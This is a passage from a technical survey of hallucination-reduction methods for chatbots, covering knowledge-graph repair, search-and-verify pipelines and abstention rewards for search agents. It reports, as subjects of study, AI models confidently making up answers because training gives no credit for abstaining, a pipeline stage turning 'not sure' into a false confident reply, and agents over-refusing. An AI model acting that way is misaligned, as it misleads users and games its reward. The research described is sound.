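A masked language model then reads the sentence with its gaps. Unlike GPT-2, it can use the words on both sides of a gap. For each gap i it produces a vector hᵢ, a list of numbers that describes what would fit there. Another model, based on GPT-2, turns this into a query:

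qᵢ = LM(W[eᵢ₋₁, hᵢ])

Here eᵢ₋₁ is the vector of the name that filled the previous gap, and W is a learned matrix that combines the two vectors into one. The second query therefore depends on the first title, which should help the system avoid naming the same book twice.

The query plays the part that a relation such as "written by" plays in a triple. The system starts from an entity in the conversation, here Roald Dahl, and scores every entity near it in the graph. If c is Dahl's vector and o is the vector of a candidate, the score is

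s(c, q, o) = c₁q₁o₁ + c₂q₂o₂ + c₃q₃o₃ + …

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with c = (2, 1) and q = (3, 0). A candidate with the vector (2, 1) would score 12, and one with (1, 4) would score 6.

In the four best triples for the Dahl reply, he is the writer of *The BFG*, *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, *You Only Live Twice* (a film whose screenplay he wrote) and *James and the Giant Peach*. The fifth is about his regular television appearances in *Tales of the Unexpected*, so it doesn't fit a gap after "wrote". The top two titles fill the gaps, and the reply becomes "Yes he did. He also wrote The BFG and Charlie and the Chocolate Factory."

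### Training the critic and the retriever

No dataset of replies with marked errors existed to train the critic, so Dziri and colleagues made one by adding errors to human replies from OpenDialKG. In 60% of the altered replies, they replaced names with others of the same type (one person with another, for example) that appeared in neither the conversation nor the nearby graph. In the other 40%, they swapped subject and object. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model often used for classification, to find the altered words.

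People marked the hallucinated spans in 500 of GPT-2's replies to test the critic on real errors. Of the material the critic flagged, 83% was hallucinated (its precision), and it found 61% of all the hallucinated material (its recall). Its F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, was 70%. Training on only one kind of damage lowered F1 to 56% for outside names and 38% for swaps.

The part that fills the gaps, called the retriever, trains on undamaged human replies. The system hides every name, and the retriever has to recover it. Its loss adds half of a contrastive term to the usual next-word loss. If t is the true triple and t′₁, …, t′ₙ are false ones, the contrastive term is

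−log [s(t) / (s(t) + s(t′₁) + … + s(t′ₙ))]

The fraction is the true triple's share of the total score, so the loss falls when the true triple outscores the false ones. If the true triple scores 6 and four false ones score 1 each, the share is 60% and the loss is 0.51. If one of the false triples rises to 6, the share drops to 40% and the loss rises to 0.92. (The published formula subtracts the logarithm of the total instead of adding it. That would reward high scores for false triples, so it is presumably a misprint.)

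The retriever ranked the right name first for 73% of the gaps when the false triples came from the neighbourhood of the starting entity, but for only 42% when they came from other conversations. The figure was 2% without the contrastive term and 47% without the masked language model.

When Dziri and colleagues replaced the entity vectors from GPT-2 with ones that a neural network had learned from the whole graph, the success rate fell to 13%. They suggest that the next thing to say depends more on the last few turns than on the overall shape of the graph. All these figures come from filling gaps in human replies, which should be easier than filling gaps in a draft that was already wrong.

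### What the repairs achieved

The main experiments used three chatbots: GPT-2; AdapterBot, which adds small modules for different skills to a fixed model; and GPT2-KE, which was trained on conversations expanded with facts from the graph. The automatic measure, FeQA, generates questions from a reply, answers them from the source and scores how well those answers match the reply. For the human ratings, three people judged each reply.

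| Chatbot | FeQA: draft | FeQA: repaired | Hallucinated: draft | Hallucinated: repaired | Fluent: draft | Fluent: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 97.5% | 56.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| AdapterBot | 23.1 | 27.2 | 95.5% | 59.0% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT2-KE | 19.5 | 26.2 | 97.0% | 58.5% | 91.5% | 86.0% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 20.35% on FeQA, from individual gains of 9%, 18% and 34%. The chatbot with the worst drafts gained the most. Human-written replies scored only 33.3, so even the small absolute gains closed a fair part of the gap between the chatbots' replies and human ones.

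The 39.98% improvement in human evaluation is also an average of relative changes. The drafts look so bad because the judges saw only replies that the critic had flagged, 200 from each chatbot. More than half of these replies still contained hallucinations after the repair.

The effect on a chatbot's whole output is therefore smaller. The critic flagged 19% of GPT-2's replies, and repair fixed about 41% of those, or about 8% of all replies. After the repair, the critic flagged 11.7% of replies, a drop of 7.3 points, which is fairly close to that estimate. Judges had earlier found hallucinations in about 21% of GPT-2's replies under the same decoding rule, so the system probably removed a little over a third of the hallucinations.

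Another experiment shows why the critic is needed. When the system skipped it and replaced every name in GPT-2's drafts, FeQA fell to 18.2, compared with 26.5 for unrepaired drafts. The retriever makes enough mistakes that using it on correct names as well as wrong ones does more harm than good.

### Why some repairs fail

Neural Path Hunter can only choose names that are close to its starting entity in the graph. In one conversation, a user asked for a book similar to *Thirteen Reasons Why*, and GPT-2 suggested "The Sea of Monsters by John Green". The critic correctly flagged Green as the wrong author, but the nearby part of the graph covered *Thirteen Reasons Why*, so the system replaced his name with Jay Asher, who wrote that novel but not *The Sea of Monsters*. Dziri and colleagues suggest searching several parts of the graph, or all of it, which would take more computation.

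The system also fills every gap, even when no candidate fits. In a conversation about the footballer Wayne Rooney, the best nearby triple gave his nationality, and the repaired reply said he "is married to United Kingdom". Labelling each entity as a person, a place or a work would prevent errors like this one, but the system could still name the wrong person as his spouse.

An error that the critic misses stays in the reply. GPT-2 generated the claim that a film "was written by Tony Kaye and stars Scarlett Johansson", and both names were wrong. The critic flagged only Johansson. The repaired reply had the right actor next to the wrong writer, which may make the remaining error more believable.

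The system cannot fix errors that are not in a name. If a draft said that Dahl never wrote for children, there would be no wrong name to replace. The system can also leave errors from earlier turns in place. In another test conversation, one speaker loves *Romeo and Juliet*, and the other answers that "the play was written by Kylie Scott", a present-day novelist. GPT-2 then credited Scott with *Richard III* as well. The system changed *Richard III* to *Play*, one of her novels, but still left *Romeo and Juliet* credited to her.

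### Making artificial errors harder to spot

Das and colleagues addressed the critic's training data by building FADE, a collection of eight types of artificial error. They did so because an arbitrary outside name is often easy to spot, while the most common real errors involve a name that closely resembles the right one. The table shows what each type might put in place of Christopher Nolan in a reply about who directed *The Dark Knight*. It also gives the F1 of the best detector for each type, first for deciding whether a reply contains an error and then for finding the wrong words.

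| Type of error | Replacement for "Christopher Nolan" | F1: replies | F1: words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic, soft | Steven Spielberg | 74.8 | 64.1 |
| Extrinsic, hard | Joe Biden | 87.4 | 72.1 |
| Extrinsic, grouped | Warner Bros. | 91.3 | 80.7 |
| Extrinsic, after errors in earlier turns | Warner Bros. | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Intrinsic, soft | The Dark Knight Rises | 87.1 | 78.8 |
| Intrinsic, hard | United States of America | 90.9 | 84.4 |
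| Intrinsic, repeated from earlier | Batman Begins | 88.0 | 82.7 |
| Intrinsic, after errors in earlier turns | The Dark Knight | 91.3 | 83.7 |

To make soft extrinsic errors, they combined all the graph's facts about each entity into one document, then used BM25, a search-engine formula based on shared words, to find the entity of the same type with the most similar facts. For hard errors, they used the least similar entity of that type. For grouped errors, they used an entity of a related type, such as a company in place of a person. For intrinsic errors, they ranked the triples around the original name by a weighted average of BM25 and the similarity of the triples' vectors. To imitate errors that carry over from earlier turns, they changed names in at least half of the recent turns.

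The detectors did worst on soft extrinsic errors, which are the most common kind in practice. Even a detector trained only on these errors missed 31% of the replies that contained one.

Das and colleagues also mixed the eight types in different proportions. Their best F1 for replies, 90.8%, was on a mixture in which 62.5% of the replies contain errors. Flagging every reply in that mixture would score 77%. On the mixture designed to match GPT-2's real errors, where about 28% of replies are wrong, the best score was 77.7%, and flagging every reply would score about 43%. The second result is more relevant to a working chatbot and is a larger improvement over flagging everything.

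A more realistic test used 500 replies that people had checked. A detector trained on Neural Path Hunter's artificial errors scored 83.8% for replies and 68.2% for words. The best detector trained on FADE used a smaller model and scored 94.0% and 85.7%. But 300 of the replies contained the same kind of artificial material that the FADE detectors had trained on. The other 200 were real GPT-2 replies, and the paper gives no separate score for them. The detector trained on the realistic mixture scored only 70.3% for words, about two points above the Neural Path Hunter detector.

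The detectors transferred poorly to other kinds of hallucination. On FaithDial, the best one scored 71.4%, compared with 81.6% for a classifier trained on general examples of entailment. On BEGIN, another test of whether dialogue replies keep to their source, the scores were 55.1% and 61.1%. Classifiers trained on entailment, BEGIN or FaithDial transferred even worse to FADE, scoring only 12.5% to 22.1% on its 500 checked replies. Personal remarks and added details, which are common in FaithDial, seem to need a different detector from wrong names. Das and colleagues did not connect their detectors to a repair system, so it is unknown how much they would have improved the final replies.

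### Choosing between drafts

In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept the graph but dropped the critic and the gaps. Their system, built on BART, recognises names and relations in the conversation and adds information from the graph to the vectors of those words. Each word's vector becomes

w + w_local + w_global

where w is the ordinary vector, w_local describes the matching entity or relation, and w_global is a weighted mixture of all the triples supplied. The system writes four candidate replies and gives each to a second model, which estimates how probable the supplied path through the graph would be, given the conversation and that reply. It keeps the reply with the highest estimate. In a conversation about *X-Men 2*, for example, the path runs from that film to its director, Bryan Singer, and on to *Superman Returns*, so a reply that mentions both Singer and his other film should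 win.

Human judges rated 81.7% of RHO's replies faithful, compared with 75.0% for BART and 72.7% for GPT-2, both with Neural Path Hunter. The comparison with BART is fairer because RHO also uses BART. Ji and colleagues report that gap as statistically significant, but three people judged each of only 100 replies per system, and a seven-point difference in a sample that size could easily be chance. Choosing among the four candidates added only one point, so most of any improvement came from the extra graph information.

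Their results also make Neural Path Hunter's gain look less certain. When they ran it on GPT-2, FeQA rose from 39.6 to 40.8, a relative gain of 3% instead of the 9% in the original experiment. They used beam search, while the original experiment used greedy decoding, which may explain part of the difference.

RHO fails when none of its candidates is right. When asked for the genre of *Windtalkers*, a war film with Nicolas Cage, it answered "Sci-Fi" because the triples included the actor but not the genre. Neural Path Hunter would have lacked the same fact.

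### Hiding the names before the model writes

Larger models still stray from the graph, even when given the right fact. In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) gave several models conversations from OpenDialKG together with the exact triple for the next reply. A judge model then looked in each reply for the name that completes the triple, and the score measured how well that name matched the correct one. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 86.6 without fine-tuning. On a smaller set of conversations, the 7B version scored 85.2, against 55.6 for a fine-tuned system from *Generative Subgraph Retrieval for Knowledge Graph-Grounded Dialog Generation* (2024). That system has to find the relevant part of the graph itself, which probably explains some of the gap.

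Sheikhi and colleagues then replaced every name in the conversation and the triple with a label such as "Person1" before the model wrote its reply. The model can't associate other films or books with "Person1", so it has to use the triple. The score rose from 86.6 to 90.1 for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 85.2 to 91.2 for QwQ, a reasoning model of similar size. It rose by only 0.3 points for the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1.

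This reverses the order of Neural Path Hunter, which hides names only after the model has used them. It also removes the need for a critic. But the score only measures whether the reply used the supplied fact, so it doesn't detect false facts the reply added. Some of the gain may also come from easier matching. A reply containing "RDJ" loses points if the triple contains "Robert Downey Jr.", while "Person1" has only one form.

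A usable chatbot would also have to put the real names back. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) describes a customer support system that does this. It turns a message such as "Alex, order ORD-1234 delayed" into a small graph, replaces the name, order number and product with labels, has a model write a formal or sympathetic reply, and then restores the originals by lookup. Because the lookup doesn't use a learned query, it can't retrieve the wrong order number for a label that was filled correctly from the message. The replies preserved significantly more of the customer's details than those from a version without the graph, but the effect was small, and Shrivastava and colleagues call the overall recovery rate modest. The method protects only what the customer wrote and doesn't check whether anything else in the reply is true.

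### Checking claims instead of names

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, also drafted, checked and repaired answers, but prompted one large language model to do all three. Their method, KGR, splits a draft into claims, picks out the important entities and fetches their triples from the public knowledge graph Wikidata. It then selects the relevant triples, checks each claim against them and rewrites the draft. For example, it can correct a wrong birth date for Chopin's father and use the corrected date in the answer.

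KGR can repeat the process to fix errors that a single pass would leave. For example, one question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. ChatGPT's draft gave his place of death as Moscow. The first pass changed this to Rome, but the draft then had Rome as the capital of Russia's Central Federal District. The second pass changed the region to Lazio.

Guan and colleagues tested about 50 questions from each of three collections. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answer exactly matched the key.

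| Questions | No graph | Triples supplied before answering | KGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Question | 22.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Mintaka | 42.9% | 48.0% | 53.1% |
| HotpotQA | 18.4% | 28.0% | 32.7% |

The graph clearly helped on simple questions. It is much less certain that repairing a draft works better than supplying the facts first, because the difference of four or five points amounts to only two or three questions. Most of KGR's failures came from finding entities and selecting facts. When the model picked out entities to look up, only 45% were relevant, and it missed 40% of those it needed. A more capable model would still need the right facts to correct a draft, even if it rewrote sentences well.

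Other methods limit how much a repair can change. In *GraphEval* (2024), a language model corrects one suspect triple at a time, and a second step writes the correction into the draft. No step handles the full source and the full draft together, which is meant to discourage other changes. The repair prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, tells the model to delete a flagged claim if it can't verify the claim and has no supported replacement. Neural Path Hunter lacked this option. In the Rooney example, deleting the claim about his wife would have been better than saying he was married to a country.

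A small, separate critic is still useful with current models. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a graph network to judge each name that a language model gives as an answer, using the question and the surrounding graph. When the system returned the rejected names to the model for another try, the F1 of the answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. The critic trained on errors that a language model had made, not on guesses about what such errors look like. However, Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new critic for each combination of model and search method. The model could also choose only names from the retrieved part of the graph, so the critic never had to catch an outside name like *The Time Machine*.

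Language models are now also used to trace an error through a conversation, as two of FADE's types require. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) prompts a model to find the earliest turn with a hallucination, quote the exact words, propose a correction, and label each later error as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. A repair system with that information could correct the earlier error about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* as well as the latest reply.

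### Getting a graph that has the answer

Neural Path Hunter used OpenDialKG, which links its conversations to the relevant triples. Ordinary conversations have no such links and may concern something that no graph covers. Language models can now build graphs from documents, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a case in which GPT-4 took 281 minutes to process one million tokens. Many systems must also rebuild the whole graph after a small change to the documents, although newer methods can update parts of it.

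Another option is to build a small graph for each question. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), a language model repeatedly picks a triple from its own graph, then either adds related triples or corrects that one against retrieved text. This removes the need for a ready-made graph, but the model's mistakes can enter the graph. The correction prompt also lets the model return a triple unchanged if it finds no better version, so a false triple can survive when the search finds nothing useful.

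## Searching, drafting and checking in separate steps

Most questions that people ask a chatbot aren't covered by a knowledge graph. Wikipedia and the web cover much more, but as ordinary text, so a system can't fill a gap with an entry from a graph the way Neural Path Hunter did. It has to find a page, pick out the relevant part and reword it. From 2022 onwards, researchers built chatbots that do these jobs in separate steps, and others that draft a reply first and then check it. Their language models are now far out of date, so the percentages reported for them no longer apply, but chatbots that search today still need the same steps and can fail in the same ways.

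### Search, extract, reply

Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, introduced SeeKeR, in which one model with 2.7 billion weights does three jobs in turn. First, it reads the conversation and writes a search query. Bing returns pages, and the system keeps five. The model then reads the conversation with these pages and copies out one or more relevant sentences. Finally, it reads the conversation with those sentences, but without the pages, and writes the reply.

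An earlier chatbot, BlenderBot 2, wrote its replies straight from the pages. It sometimes combined facts from different pages wrongly, or ignored the pages and gave a generic reply. Extracting the sentences first was meant to prevent both problems.

Crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each chatbot and judged every reply as they went. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Chatbot | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging |
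|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 (no search) | 36.2 | 9.1 | 78.7 |
| BlenderBot 2 (search) | 27.9 | 4.2 | 83.5 |
| SeeKeR (search and extraction) | 46.5 | 3.9 | 90.4 |

The difference in errors between SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 is too small to mean anything. But SeeKeR gave many more knowledgeable replies, about 12 for every error, compared with 7 for BlenderBot 2. So the extra step mainly let the chatbot share more knowledge without making more errors.

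Even with search, the model often got facts wrong. In another test, models continued a sentence about each of 100 subjects in the news in January 2022. Depending on the version, SeeKeR included something false in 42% to 58% of its continuations, compared with 62% for GPT-3, a much larger model that could not search.

### Drafting before searching

A chatbot can also search after it drafts a reply. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) describes one that looks up the claims in its draft and then rewrites the draft. In one example, the chatbot first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the artist Joan Miró. It searched, found no evidence for this, and replaced the claim with a sourced remark about her flower arranging.

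In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) made the editor a separate system that can revise any model's text. It writes questions about the draft, searches the web for answers and changes only the parts that disagree with what it finds. In LaMDA's answers to conversational questions, RARR raised the share of sentences fully supported by a source from 13% to 28%.

### WikiChat's seven stages

*WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combines rewording search results with checking the chatbot's own draft. It uses both because a chatbot that only rewords what it finds can't say much when the search finds little, and checking a draft doesn't add news from after the chatbot's training.

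| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | The conversation | A query and the period it concerns, then three passages from Wikipedia |
| 2. Extract | The passages | Bullet points with the relevant facts |
| 3. Draft | The conversation | A reply from the model's memory |
| 4. Split | That reply | Single claims that make sense on their own, then two passages for each |
| 5. Check | Each claim and its passages | A verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information |
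| 6. Compose | The bullet points and the supported claims | A new reply |
| 7. Refine | The new reply | Comments on its relevance, style, repetition and dates, then the final reply |

Stages 3 to 5 don't depend on stages 1 and 2, so the two branches run at the same time. Stage 5 keeps only claims with the verdict "supported". In the version built on GPT-4, about 27% of the claims in the final replies came from the checked draft and the rest from the search.

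To test it, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious user and talk to each chatbot about 60 topics. A third of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed articles, a third were obscure, and a third concerned events from early 2023, after the models' training data ended. Crowdworkers then checked each of the chatbots' claims against Wikipedia.

| Topics | GPT-4 alone: claims supported | WikiChat: claims supported | Claims in WikiChat's draft that passed its check |
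|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Obscure | 56.0% | 94.6% | 55.4% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% | 43.8% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

The gain on popular topics is small because GPT-4 already did well on them. The gain on the other topics is very large, although the test favors WikiChat. A claim counts as supported only if Wikipedia supports it, and WikiChat draws on Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against GPT-4. This bias can hardly explain the 51-point gap on recent events, about which GPT-4 had little information.

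The last column suggests that the check also threw away true claims. Stage 3 uses the same instructions as the plain GPT-4 chatbot, so its drafts should have been about as accurate. But on popular topics only 80% of the draft's claims passed, while people found support for 95% of plain GPT-4's claims. The conversations were different, so the comparison is rough. The search made up for the loss by supplying other facts, and WikiChat's replies contained 3.6 claims on average, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4.

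Semnani and colleagues also asked 40 people to chat about a recent topic with either WikiChat or GPT-4. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. The users' ratings were much closer, at 3.8 out of 5 for WikiChat and 3.4 for GPT-4. Some users praised their conversations with GPT-4, apparently without noticing that it had made up a good deal. When one user asked about *Reality*, a 2023 film about a whistleblower, GPT-4 described a thriller set in a virtual reality game.

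### Checking without a source

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses no search at all. One model does everything:

1. It answers the request as usual.
2. It reads the request and its draft, and writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
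4. It reads the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a revised reply.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago, Queens and Boston, so the revised list keeps only Trump.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several versions of step 3. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go and can see the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question separately, without seeing the draft. A further version adds a step that compares each of these answers with the draft and marks any conflict.

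They tested Llama 65B on 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, and on requests for short biographies. An automatic checker with access to retrieved text scored the biographies. The biography counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Version | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Supported facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
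|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 0.59 | 2.95 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The factored version removed almost three quarters of the wrong names, but it also lost more than a third of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, which is true only in comparison with the drop in wrong names. The method did better on biographies, where the version with the comparison step halved the unsupported facts and lost only about one in twenty supported facts.

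Checking can also add right answers. On 418 questions with several short answers each, checking raised the share of the model's answers that were right from 40% to 50%, and the share of all the right answers that the model gave from 38% to 46%.

### Why the checker should not see the draft

The method depends on the model being able to correctly answer questions about facts it got wrong in its draft. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, since listing people born in Boston is harder than saying where one person was born. Still, the model could often have used its answers to rule out wrong names.

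The model tends to repeat the draft when it is in its context, so separate answers did better than joint ones. They raised the share of supported facts in biographies modestly, from 60.8% to 63.7%, and the comparison step then raised it to 71.4%. Yes/no questions can cause the same problem because they contain the draft's claim, as in "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether or not the claim was true. On a harder set of lists, when the model answered each question separately, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

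This helps explain the disagreement over whether models can correct themselves at all. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes the problem as a "blind spot", while *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves without such feedback.

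Both sides have real results to support them, because "self-correction" covers different procedures. A model asked to review its answer still sees that answer and gets no new information. Chain-of-Verification breaks the answer into questions that the model can answer without seeing the original answer. Similarly, GPT-4 recognised most of its snowballing errors in a new session. Facts are probably also easier to check this way than reasoning, because a birthplace can be checked on its own, while a step in an argument depends on the steps before it.

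Neither procedure can supply a fact that the model never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. A model that wrongly believes Bloomberg was born in New York will put him on the list and then confirm the error when it checks.

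The biography test also included the 2023 version of Perplexity, a system that searches. The checker found support for 61.6% of Perplexity's facts and 71.4% of those from Llama with Chain-of-Verification. But Perplexity did better on very rare facts, where a model's memory is weakest. Its biographies were also more than three times as long, with about 25 supported facts each, compared with 9 for Llama. A reader who wants a full account might well prefer them, even with more errors.

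### What each stage loses

Every extra stage is also another chance to go wrong. Suppose a search finds the right page for 90% of claims, and a checker judges 90% of claims correctly. If the failures are independent, the share of claims that get through both stages correctly is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81%. Three such stages would leave 73%, and seven would leave 48%. Real stages differ, and one that only polishes the wording should lose much less than one that has to find a page.

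Shuster and colleagues measured some of these losses in SeeKeR by giving its later steps perfect inputs. They scored how much the words of each reply overlapped with the sentence a person had chosen as the best source. The score was 8.3 with a live search, 12.7 when the model received the right document, and 21.6 when it received the right sentence. SeeKeR therefore lost information both in finding the document and in finding the sentence within it. The score exaggerates the loss, because a reply based on a different but equally good sentence gets little credit.

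Whether the search and the checker fail independently makes only a limited difference to the 81%. If they always failed on the same claims, 90% would get through both stages, and if they never did, 80% would. Independence matters far more when one stage is supposed to catch another's errors. Suppose 10% of a draft's claims are false and the checker is wrong about 10% of claims. If its mistakes are unrelated to the draft's, about 1% of the claims are false and still pass the check. If it is wrong about exactly the claims that the draft got wrong, all 10% pass.

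The steps often fail together. A checker that sees the draft may repeat its errors, and one built on the same model has learned the same falsehoods. Subjects the model has learned little about also tend to have little coverage in other sources. WikiChat found nothing usable in its search or its draft in 19% of turns on obscure topics, compared with 1% on popular ones.

The wording of a search can also favour the draft's claim. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a draft contains the claim that California produces the most peaches. When they used the draft's sentence as the query, the search found an article that made the same claim. When RARR instead searched with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", it found a newer article that named South Carolina. California is the largest producer, so the draft was right, but a search that repeats a draft's claim can also find support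 for a false one. A neutral question is more likely to find sources that disagree with the draft, though those sources may be wrong.

A later stage can turn an earlier stage's admission of ignorance into a confident answer. When WikiChat has no usable information, it skips the composing stage and passes "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the refining stage, which is meant to make the wording fit the conversation. In one such case, a user had asked whether the characters in the film *M3GAN* face any ethical dilemmas. The refined reply was that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, but that the chatbot didn't want to spoil the plot by giving details.

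### Wrong pages and loose citations

Some errors come from the source. SeeKeR gave the wrong birth year for the director Wong Kar-wai because it used the film site IMDb, which listed 1956, while Wikipedia lists 1958. In other cases, the source is right but the model misreads it. SeeKeR credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander, because a page it had found mentioned both authors.

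An irrelevant page can introduce an error into a correct draft. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. Such edits became more common when the step that tests whether the page disagrees with the draft was removed.

Correcting a fact can also leave in place a conclusion that depended on the error. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five, a model reasoned that he has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. RARR's edits made answers to simple factual questions about 5% more accurate, but made answers to questions that needed several steps of reasoning slightly less accurate.

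Citations don't solve these problems, because a cited page may not support the claim, though users might reasonably assume it does. LaMDA cited a source in 65% of the replies that needed one, and known sources supported 73% of its replies that made claims about the world. Semnani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that only 58.7% of the facts stated by Bing Chat, a commercial chatbot based on GPT-4, were supported by the pages it retrieved.

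Newer models still make this kind of error. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, studied replies that models write after a search engine, calculator or other tool has returned the right data. Some replies contradicted the data or added to it. Others left out something the user had asked for, or offered to do something that no available tool could do, such as make a booking. Ivanov and colleagues describe these errors as widespread, but they inserted many of the errors in their dataset on purpose, so its proportions don't show how often each kind occurs in use. Detectors trained on other kinds of hallucination did poorly on these replies, and training on examples with tools removed much of this shortfall.

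A missing page is harder for a chatbot to handle than a wrong one, because the correct response is to decline to answer. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot hallucinations in 808 Korean conversations about finance, each with a set of retrieved passages. In about a tenth of the conversations, the passages resembled the question but did not contain the answer. All the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were weakest at judging when a refusal was justified. Adding a second model as a checker therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot will decline to answer when its search fails.

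### Time and money

Separate steps make replies slower and more expensive. The GPT-4 version of WikiChat took 26.6 seconds per reply, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone. Searching Wikipedia took only 0.2 seconds of each turn, so the language model caused nearly all the delay. Five people in the user study complained about the wait. At 2023 prices, this version cost 19.6 cents per claim, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4 alone. That comes to about 71 cents per reply, compared with less than 2. The ratio of about 40 to 1 reflects the extra work the steps involve.

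Chain-of-Verification doesn't require a search, but it still needs extra model calls. With *n* check questions, the most accurate version uses one call to write the draft, at least one to plan the questions, *n* to answer them, *n* to compare the answers with the draft, and one to write the final reply. Ten questions therefore take at least 23 calls. Many of these can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. The agreement check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA took only three calls, but it could only accept or withhold a whole answer.

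A developer can reduce some of this overhead through training. Semnani and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of each WikiChat stage in 750 simulated conversations, then fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on the records. The smaller model ran all the stages in 7.6 seconds per reply, and Wikipedia supported 91.1% of its claims. After fine-tuning, it no longer needed to write out its reasoning at the checking stage, and the composing and refining stages could be merged with no measured loss.

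Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, moved self-checking into training, so the user no longer has to wait for it. The model judges the facts in its own drafts from memory, and further training steers it towards the drafts it judged more accurate. But the model's false beliefs affect its judgements, so training could reinforce those beliefs.

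### Models that run their own search

In SeeKeR and WikiChat, a programmer fixed the order of the steps. A *search agent* is a model that decides when to search, whether to search again after reading the results, and when to answer. It writes queries, picks out evidence and composes the answer in one continuous process, and only the search engine is separate. Developers train such agents mainly by reinforcement learning on the final answer.

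Like ordinary accuracy tests, this training usually gives no credit for abstaining, so an agent that has found nothing scores no worse if it makes up an answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding abstention.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions that require several facts, using a search engine for Wikipedia. Before rewarding abstention, they estimated for each training question the probability *p* that an agent trained without it would answer correctly. They treated any value below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is then

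1 − p^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

When γ is 1, the agent should answer only if its chance of success is above 50%. Lowering γ to 0.2 reduces that threshold to about 25%. For a question with a 40% chance of success, the average reward for answering is 0.4. The reward for abstaining is 0.6 when γ is 1 but only 0.17 when γ is 0.2, so the agent should answer only at the lower setting. If the chance is 5%, the agent should abstain even at the lower setting, where the reward for abstaining is 0.45. The lower setting is meant to offset the fact that abstaining is much easier to learn than a long search.

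The agent tries each question several times during training. An attempt that finds the evidence and answers correctly earns the full reward, while one that finds nothing earns more by abstaining than by guessing wrongly. The agent can therefore learn to tell these two situations apart, even though the reward depends on the question and not directly on what the search finds.

A second adjustment guards against the constant refusal that Gao, Huang and others had seen in *KARL*. It lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains more often than the estimates suggest it should, and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

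The table gives percentages of questions, averaged over three test sets. The percentage of wrong answers is 100 minus the percentages of right answers and abstentions. All these agents had first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
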